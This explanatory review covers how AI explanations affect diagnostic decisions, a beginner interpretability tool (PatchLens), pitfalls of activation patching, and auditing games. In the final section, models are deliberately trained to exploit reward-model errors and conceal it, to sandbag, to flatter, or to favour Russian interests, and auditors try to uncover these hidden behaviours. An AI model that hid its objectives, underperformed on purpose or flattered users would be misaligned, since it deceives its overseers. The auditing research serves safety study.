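The groups that saw explanations followed the AI more than the group that saw only its prediction, whether the AI was right or wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect, although their extra harm compared with the prediction alone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035). Similar photographs, which did well in the review of clinicians, were also associated with larger losses here when the AI was wrong.

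Written reasons still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasons would beat the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But participants averaged 75.8% with the AI's help, and would have scored 83.3% by copying it every time. The explanations seem to have made people defer to the AI more often without making them much better at choosing when to defer. The averages also give equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, though patients would not consider them equally bad.

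A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support them, so its text did not record how the classifier had reached its answer. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, a standard warning sign. Its explanations rarely invented such signs, but they often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see, which a lay reader would struggle to dispute. When the AI was right, written reasons had the clearest advantage over heatmaps and similar photographs among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, participants found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

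Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions did not mislead them as they had misled the lay participants, and the physicians did best with the prediction alone. This suggests that medical knowledge protects people from bad advice, but the physicians' accuracy without AI was so low that bad advice could not have reduced it much. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the two groups' tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. They recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of experience on the physicians' task. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the version published in *Nature Medicine*, reports that the effect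 of persuasive explanations weakens sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

Other studies give less reason to rely on professional training. The hospital clinicians were less accurate when they saw biased predictions, with or without heatmaps. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, and their confidence did not correspond to whether the tool was right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers who received AI feedback, though many of the qualified radiographers may have qualified only recently.

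The timing of the AI's suggestion also matters. In the dermatology experiments, both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Asking users to commit to an answer first is therefore a sensible precaution, and it doesn't require a better explanation method.

### Beginners as experimenters

The people in these studies could accept or reject an explanation, but they could not test it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that lets beginners run their own experiments on large open models, using the logit lens and activation patching without programming. The website displays a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the logit lens's top token for that activation.

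The user patches by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. In the main example, one prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the other has the same wording but names the Colosseum instead. Dragging the layer-20 activation at "Tower" onto the last piece of "Colosseum" changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Before designing the website, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Ten finished the exercise, and nine of them found signs of something interesting. One student wrote a prompt with the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The "steward" result could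 reflect a gender stereotype, but the lens might return "steward" for many prompts about aircraft crews. The student was unsure how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this result.

Most participants could write a single prompt without much trouble but struggled to design a set that would test an idea. One participant generated more graphs than they could look at. Some students declined to say what they thought of the methods, and others trusted the logit lens because of conversations with the workshop's staff rather than because of its output. Several wanted a way to test whether the model used the information the lens displayed, which is why PatchLens includes patching.

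Ten philosophy students from a later year then tried the first complete version of PatchLens for two hours. The nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68 for an acceptable score. The students needed outside help to find their way around, so the team moved the instructions from a worksheet into the tool. It also expanded the tutorial, because several students had forgotten the difference between the two techniques. Two students lost confidence in the tool after a bug produced misleading output when a prompt ended with a space. The team fixed the bug. Two others found the grid crowded, but the team kept it dense so that users could see how a prediction developed across layers.

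### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

The third study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that shows how the parts of GPT-2, a small language model, process a sentence. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports that, in an earlier study with 90 participants, the site helped non-experts understand how such models work. Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI, and analysed the results of 32 who used PatchLens and 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, the participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text.

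PatchLens users answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. This range includes zero, so the tools may have taught equally well, but Transformer Explainer may also have a sizeable advantage. About a quarter of the gap came from one question whose answers referred to the model's "weights", a word that PatchLens's guided lessons did not use. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

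PatchLens users rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5, about the same as Transformer Explainer users at 3.30. PatchLens users found their tool slightly less mentally demanding. They complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon.

The clearest difference was that 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Part of this difference comes from the tools' design. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest writing new ones, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. PatchLens users also tended to reuse the form of an example with new content. One lesson tested whether the model could identify a favourite colour that the user claimed to have mentioned earlier, and a participant asked the same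 thing about a favourite pet.

The study tested participants' knowledge of language models, including how a model predicts the next token and why a confident answer may be wrong. Participants did not have to find a fault in a model or decide whether an explanation of its behaviour was true. Testing whether people can diagnose a model would require one with a known fault, like those that researchers gave to the hospital clinicians and to data scientists using SHAP.

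General knowledge about language models may not make people better at using them either. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting studies. In one, a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made people better at judging a model's responses.

### When a patch changes nothing

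One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work", but the tool may have been working correctly. When a user drags an activation across and the answer is still "Rome", the user can't tell from the answer whether the cause is the choice of cell, the prompts or the software.

Some cells cannot have any effect because a language model processes each position using only that position and earlier ones. The activations at the opening word "The" are therefore identical in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, so swapping them changes nothing. A patch at "Tower" can also fail if it is applied at too late a layer, after the model has passed the information about the landmark to later positions. The prompts may also be unsuitable, for instance because the expected answer takes several tokens and the tool shows only the first. Sometimes the software is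 at fault, as the students in the pilot discovered.

When a patch leaves the model's answer unchanged, a researcher can take that as evidence of where the information is not, and try other layers and prompts. A beginner with one pair of prompts has no other results to compare this one with and may not know what should have happened. PatchLens helps somewhat by colouring the cells whose values changed after the patch. If colours appear but the answer stays the same, the user can tell that the patch ran, but not whether the prompts were well chosen.

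Lincroft and colleagues try to prevent this confusion partly with worked examples. The lessons give users a question, an experiment and the meaning of its result before users design anything themselves. The prompts participants later wrote suggest that these examples give people questions to ask. But participants mostly changed the subject of an example and kept its form, so the study provides little evidence that they could design a new kind of experiment.

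The team also checks every prompt in the guided lessons in advance, so that each technique clearly works the first time someone uses it. A user whose own patch later fails knows that the tool can work, and so has more reason to suspect the prompts or the choice of cell. But a beginner who has seen only successes gets no practice in interpreting a failure. The lessons could provide this practice by including a patch that should change nothing, such as the one at "The", and explaining why.

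Finally, PatchLens states the limits of each technique beside its results. A successful patch shows that one activation mattered for one pair of prompts, but not that the model stores the information only there. A small interview study supports explaining results where people see them. In *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists and six experts in other subjects at a pharmaceutical company. Unfamiliar terms and charts discouraged the subject experts from asking questions about a model. When the researchers later demonstrated annotated charts with concrete examples, subject experts felt more comfortable discussing a model's weaknesses.

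Lincroft and colleagues concede that PatchLens only partly succeeds in making its limits clear. Its users rated their own understanding higher than their test accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer. This comparison is rough because it converts a five-point rating into a percentage. The study also did not test the notes separately from the rest of the tool. Researchers could test whether the notes prevent mistakes by showing people the same patch with and without the note and asking what the patch proves.

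## How specialists test an explanation of a model's computation

In PatchLens, moving one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt to the Colosseum prompt changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A specialist would treat this as one measurement among many. Researchers usually repeat a patch across layers, token positions and pairs of prompts, as Lincroft and colleagues note. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the whole procedure with similar prompts, and at nearly every step the researcher makes a choice that can change the result.

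### From a question to a claim

A researcher who wants to know how a model recalls which city a landmark is in first checks that the model can recall it at all. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), GPT-2 XL, an older model, answered only 49.0% of the factual prompts correctly.

The researcher then chooses two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as the PatchLens pair. The Eiffel Tower prompt is the source, which supplies the activation, and the Colosseum prompt is the target, which receives it. Both end with "is in the city of", so patching between them can only show how the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead shows where the model represents the language, and swapping "city" for "country" shows where it selects which fact to recall. The two landmark names should also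 have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up, and "Colosseum" alone takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Next comes the measure. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Anything that raises both cities equally cancels out. The researcher records this difference in the source run, the target run and the patched run, and calculates

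$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{source} - \text{target}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 means that it moved the score to its value in the source run. Suppose the Paris-minus-Rome score is −3 in the target run, where the model gives "Rome" about 20 times the probability of "Paris", and 5 in the source run, where it gives "Paris" about 150 times the probability of "Rome". If the score after patching is 3, the effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 0.75.

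For this pair of prompts, replacing one activation was enough to move the score three-quarters of the way from the target run to the source run. This does not mean the activation holds 75% of the model's knowledge about the Eiffel Tower, because effects from separate patches need not add up to 1. If several components pass the same information along a chain, patching each one separately could give a score close to 1.

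It also doesn't show that the model stores the fact at that layer, because the activation includes what earlier layers have already computed. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction between where information takes effect during a run and which weights it comes from.

The score may have risen without "Paris" becoming more likely. If a patch damaged the model so that it no longer favored either city, the score would go from −3 to 0, an effect of 0.375, although the patch carried no information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. A single score cannot justify the "definitive causal claims" that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching supports.

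The researcher now repeats the patch at every layer and position. Patching the activation at the last position after the final layer always gives an effect of 1, because the model computes its next token from that activation. The informative results come from the layers where the effect moves from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt, because this suggests where the model passes the information on.

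The researcher forms a hypothesis from the sweep, for example that by layer 20 the activation at "Tower" carries the landmark's location. In PatchLens, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that activation, so it may carry more than the answer to this question. To test this, the researcher copies the same activation into a new prompt, "The Colosseum is in the country of". If the activation carries only the answer "Paris", the patch should make "Paris" more likely. If it carries the landmark's identity, or several facts about it, the model should output "France".

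Specialists should also test rival explanations of the patch's effect. An activation from an unrelated sentence might also make "Rome" less likely if the patch works by disrupting the model. If the patch carries a location, an activation from a landmark in Cairo should favour "Cairo" over "Paris". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and testing on families of prompts that were not used to form the hypothesis.

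Heimersheim and Nanda call the sweep exploratory and distinguish it from confirmatory patching, which tests a complete hypothesis. The researcher names the circuit, the set of components thought to do the task, then replaces everything outside it at once and checks that the model still gives the right answers across a wide range of prompts. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. A careful claim might be that when a prompt asks for a landmark's city, this model uses information about the landmark held in certain middle layers at the end of the landmark's name.

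### Choices that a packaged tool makes for its user

Software can run all these patches automatically, but someone still has to decide how to run them. *reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It has three patching modes, and if two texts differ in length, it copies only as many positions as the shorter one has. In its normalised results, 1.0 means that a patch completely removed the model's preference for one answer over another, whereas 1 in the formula above means that a patch completely restored a behaviour. A user who hasn't read the documentation could easily take the number to mean the opposite.

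Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter by comparing two ways of altering the prompt. One replaces the landmark with a similar one, as above. The other, which Meng and colleagues used in influential work on factual recall, keeps the prompt and adds random noise to the vectors that represent the landmark's tokens. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL's MLP layers (components that process each position separately), they found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the landmark instead. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they patched together.

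In some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts gave a sharper result than noise. Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model beyond removing the landmark. They used a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier traced the task to a circuit of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions. Some of these heads, called "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

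On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names in a matched prompt kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, at 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally guide the name movers, the effect rose to 1.04 with matched prompts but only 0.49 with noise. They recommend matched prompts, with noise as a fallback when no suitable replacement exists.

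The choice of output measure also affected the result. When Zhang and Nanda used matched prompts and measured the probability of the correct answer, the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. One reason the measures differ is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

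Measuring probability can also miss components that make the model worse. In one experiment, the altered prompt left only a 3% chance of the original answer, so no component could lower that chance by more than three percentage points. A head known to work against the right answer fell below the detection threshold, although it showed up in the logit difference. But a damaging patch can raise the logit difference, as in the Paris example. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most but still advise calculating several measures, since this takes little extra work once the model has run.

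The direction of copying also matters. A researcher can test whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour by copying its activations from a normal run into an altered one and checking whether the behaviour returns. Copying them the other way, to see whether the behaviour breaks, tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination.

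If random words replace the prompt, restoring the head alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does, because its saved value already reflects both words. Someone who only tried restoring components would find the neuron and miss the head. Breaking either one stops the model from producing "Prize", so breaking components one at a time finds both. But if either of two components can produce the answer alone, breaking just one has no effect, while restoring either one brings the answer back.

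A patch might leave the output unchanged because the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere", which is what Lincroft and colleagues take an unchanged output to mean. It might also do so because the patched activation had an effect only in combination with a second activation, or because the target run had another source for the same answer.

Patching several components together raises a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using noise. The largest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects from patching the layers one at a time, respectively. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so the effect should be attributed to the group as a whole. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and patching groups only when the individual effects look small.

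Altering different words in the same sentence can reveal different parts of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name mover heads when they changed the second "John", but almost every method they tried found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". A researcher who had tested only one alteration could have published a circuit without its most important heads.

### One circuit with many scores

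Once researchers have proposed a circuit, they usually score how faithfully it reproduces the model's behaviour. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six choices in how to run this test, including whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, and what to put in place of the removed activations. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these choices.

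Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the name task recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Cutting connections raised the score. The score tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from a single altered prompt, rather than an average over many, and when they ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below zero. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

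The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage calculation. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3, averaging the differences first gives a score of about 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. In the real data, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but work poorly on many individual prompts.

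Some of this variation arises because different tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a program, so its workings were already known. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both, but replacing it with zeros breaks the network. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on such networks, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined to match the way they removed activations.

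Some of the variation also comes from choices that few researchers would think changed the question they were asking. Averaging in a different order changed the score, as did using more examples to compute an average activation. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they obtained it. These results come from GPT-2 small and other small networks, and Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to six billion parameters, so the size of the effects could be quite different in current models.

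Advice from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps these recommendations and makes them stricter. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests each set of heads for both removal and recovery, in both patching directions, and scores the set as a whole to include interactions between heads. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching result as an average over a defined population of tests, and the definition includes a record of how the components were chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* looks for a pattern across several experiments: patching restores the behaviour, deletion destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

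### Backup components

One problem that careful choices do not remove is that a model can compensate when a researcher deletes part of it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer caused another to make up for it in factual recall. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

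When a researcher removes a component, later components can compensate for the loss, which makes the removed component look less important than it is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the score for the right answer, removing it would lower the score by only 0.6, because later components would add back 1.4. A drop of that size is often still large enough to notice, but it understates the head's normal effect.

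In the name task, two mechanisms produce the recovery. *Copy Suppression* (2023) deleted the three name movers and measured the contribution of every later head before and after. Some heads had little effect in normal runs and began copying the right name only after the deletion. Two others normally lower the right name's score, and they lowered it less after the deletion, which accounted for 39% of the recovery. A researcher who looked only for spare copies of the name movers would have missed these two heads.

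Measuring each later head in this way can expose compensation, but only if the researcher already suspects it and knows roughly where to look. Deleting heads in pairs would reveal some backups without the researcher having to suspect them first, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore more than 10,000 pairs, and deleting a pair isn't enough if a third head can also compensate. An expert who knows about this problem can interpret a small effect cautiously, but can't tell from that knowledge alone whether a particular effect is small only because other heads compensated.

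Deleting an attention head shows how the model behaves without it, but doesn't measure how much the head contributes in a normal run. A head can contribute most of a result in a normal run even if deleting it would barely change that result, because another head would take over.

### Patches that open an unused route

Researchers often suspect that a concept takes up only a small part of an activation, corresponding to a direction within it. They can then patch along that direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes the model's output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use.

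The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs the same number it receives. For an input of *x*, the first unit holds *x* but has no connection to the output. The second always holds 0, though any other value would be doubled and added to the output. The third holds *x* and passes it to the output, so the network uses this unit to produce its output.

An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines the first and second units equally gives the same output. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch looks successful even though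 it leaves the third unit unchanged. It uses the difference in the first unit, which can't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally idle.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the model has to represent whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

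| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP layer, removing the "disconnected" part of the direction, which is the part that could not influence the output, eliminated most of the effect. Patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, but "disconnected" there means only that the three name mover heads cannot read that part.

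Patching can mislead in the same way on the landmark prompts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed a recalled fact when patched, such as the Eiffel Tower's city from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. A researcher who saw only the successful patch would probably conclude that the layer stored the fact.

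Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion can wrongly rule out a genuine direction. When they remove the disconnected part from the third unit's direction in the toy network, patching changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, one-fifth of the full effect, so the route that the network really uses would count as an illusion.

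That figure comes from patching with a shortened direction, because removing part of a direction shortens it and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. Rescaling the genuine direction to its original length changes the output all the way to 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps two-fifths of its effect, more than the genuine one keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network. GPT-2's MLP layers have far more outputs, so the result from this toy network doesn't show that the test fails there.

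They also question the evidence from real models. In the name task, the MLP patch changed at most 4.2% of answers, which they would report as finding nothing. They add that halving the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference, may mean very little, for example if the name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. The warning is fair, but the example doesn't fit this case, because GPT-2 small normally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving the logit difference would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

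The objection to the landmark experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may have produced a direction that only yields the answer from the source prompt. Wu and colleagues would train on many facts and test on others. But this criticism does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

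The two groups disagree more about what to call the effect than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also found the position of the names in the residual stream, where patching gave the intended answer about 70% of the time. They found little sign of it in the MLP layer, where patching gave the intended answer 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues agree that directions like the one in the MLP layer will be common, and consider them a fact about the geometry of activations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate, and because they found one even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. On either view, a successful patch along a trained direction does not by itself show that the model normally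 uses that direction.

Later research has not settled how often this misleads people in practice. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patching and related methods commonly push activations away from their normal values, and analysed when this is harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds cases in which researchers know which interventions are misleading and can therefore score methods for detecting them. Until such methods prove reliable, it is sensible to follow the advice of Makelov and colleagues to look for directions in the residual stream, where later components must read what earlier ones wrote, and to check a direction's role by more than its effect on the output.

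### What can become a rule

Software could enforce some of these lessons, because they need no judgement. A tool can block comparisons between prompts whose tokens do not line up. It can report the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" separately, run each patch in both directions, and save every setting. It can also replace an activation with itself, which must leave the output unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, includes this check. The check would catch some software faults, but not a badly chosen prompt.

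Other rules help only if the person following them chooses well. A tool can require a second altered prompt but cannot easily identify which one would be informative. To study how models answer multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of prompts that changes the letter of the correct answer and another that changes its content. The two sets separate choosing an answer from matching it to a letter, but only because the researchers had already thought that the model might do these in different steps. Similarly, a checklist can require a rival explanation, but a user can satisfy it with one that nobody would have believed.

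A fixed threshold keeps researchers from picking heads by eye, but they still need judgment to interpret the results. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured probability, this rule missed the harmful head because the altered prompt left the probability almost no room to fall. Someone had to know this to recognize that the missing result reflected the measure and not the head.

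Experience seems to matter most when specialists decide which behaviour to explain, which parts of the model to treat as units, and whether a small effect deserves another experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda base their advice on their own practice and do not test whether following it leads to more accurate conclusions. A blind test on a model with a known fault could show whether it does.

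## Blind tests of auditing tools by human teams and software agents

An auditing game is a blind test of auditing tools. A red team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is use some tools to investigate the model, then report what they think the behaviour is. The organisers can mark the report because they know the answer. An audit of an ordinary model is harder to mark because nobody has a complete list of its faults.

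A team's score in a blind test depends on both the tools and the people using them. The auditors must choose a tool, run it on suitable prompts, notice the relevant output, interpret it, and check their interpretation. A team can fail because its tool produced nothing useful or because nobody recognised the useful output. A human team can't show which happened by auditing the same model again without the tool, because it already knows the answer from the first round.

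### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game in which human teams tried to detect an objective planted in a model. Reward models produce scores that are supposed to predict which answers people would prefer, but they make systematic mistakes, and a model trained on their scores can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this and to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were among the techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

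Finding some of the odd behaviours is easier than finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. They tested it on an open copy of this model, which has dozens of separate behaviours that serve the one goal. Asked 100 general questions, the copy reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have to work out what the 16 behaviours had in common.

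Three successes out of four is also little evidence about auditors in general. If the four teams were a random sample of similar teams, the true success rate could be between about 19% and 99%. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of the people who used it.

Auditors did worse in a game where the red team trained models to deliberately underperform on tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that no method reliably identified these models, though methods that used the models' internals were more promising than prompts alone.

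### Agents in place of teams

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with investigator agents. Human auditors vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for a statistical comparison is close to impossible. An agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, so researchers can run it many times both with and without a tool.

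Bricken and colleagues' agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used the interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts at the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Some of that gain probably came from having more attempts. At 13% each, four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time, though something would still have to pick out the right answer.

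Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. But they had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be higher here than on a new target. The 13% is also not directly comparable to the human teams' three out of four, because one run of an agent is a much smaller effort than a team's investigation. Some of the agent's failures resembled those of human auditors, but others, such as losing track of what it had already done in a long investigation, did not. Bricken and colleagues say this limits what their results can show about which tools would help people.

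### Fifty-six targets and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* has 56 targets because a tool that works on one target may just happen to suit it. There are four versions of a model for each of 14 hidden behaviours, which include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All the targets in the main experiment are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

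Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained "transcript" models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained "document" models on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour. In an earlier account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document models did so on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. A second round of training, again done in two ways, taught the models to conceal the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned to imitate answers that did not reveal it. The other method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and its models confessed less often than the SFT models.

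The investigator agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target and set its instructions. It makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and another language model marks the attempt as a success if any of the ten matches. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent in 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool. They ran 16 attempts on every target, for a total of 896 attempts per configuration and 11,648 overall.

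Seven of the 12 tools were prompt-only. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write a message as if it were the user, and text completion makes it continue text outside the chat format. Each of these three also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The seventh tool gave the agent reports from Petri, an automated auditor that had already held conversations with the target.

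The five internals tools were an SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a vector to the target's activations while the target generates text, to make its answers more honest, for example.

| What the agent had | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
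| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and an unscaffolded version of one of these tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri reports | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all prompt-only. Among the tools that use the model's internals, activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

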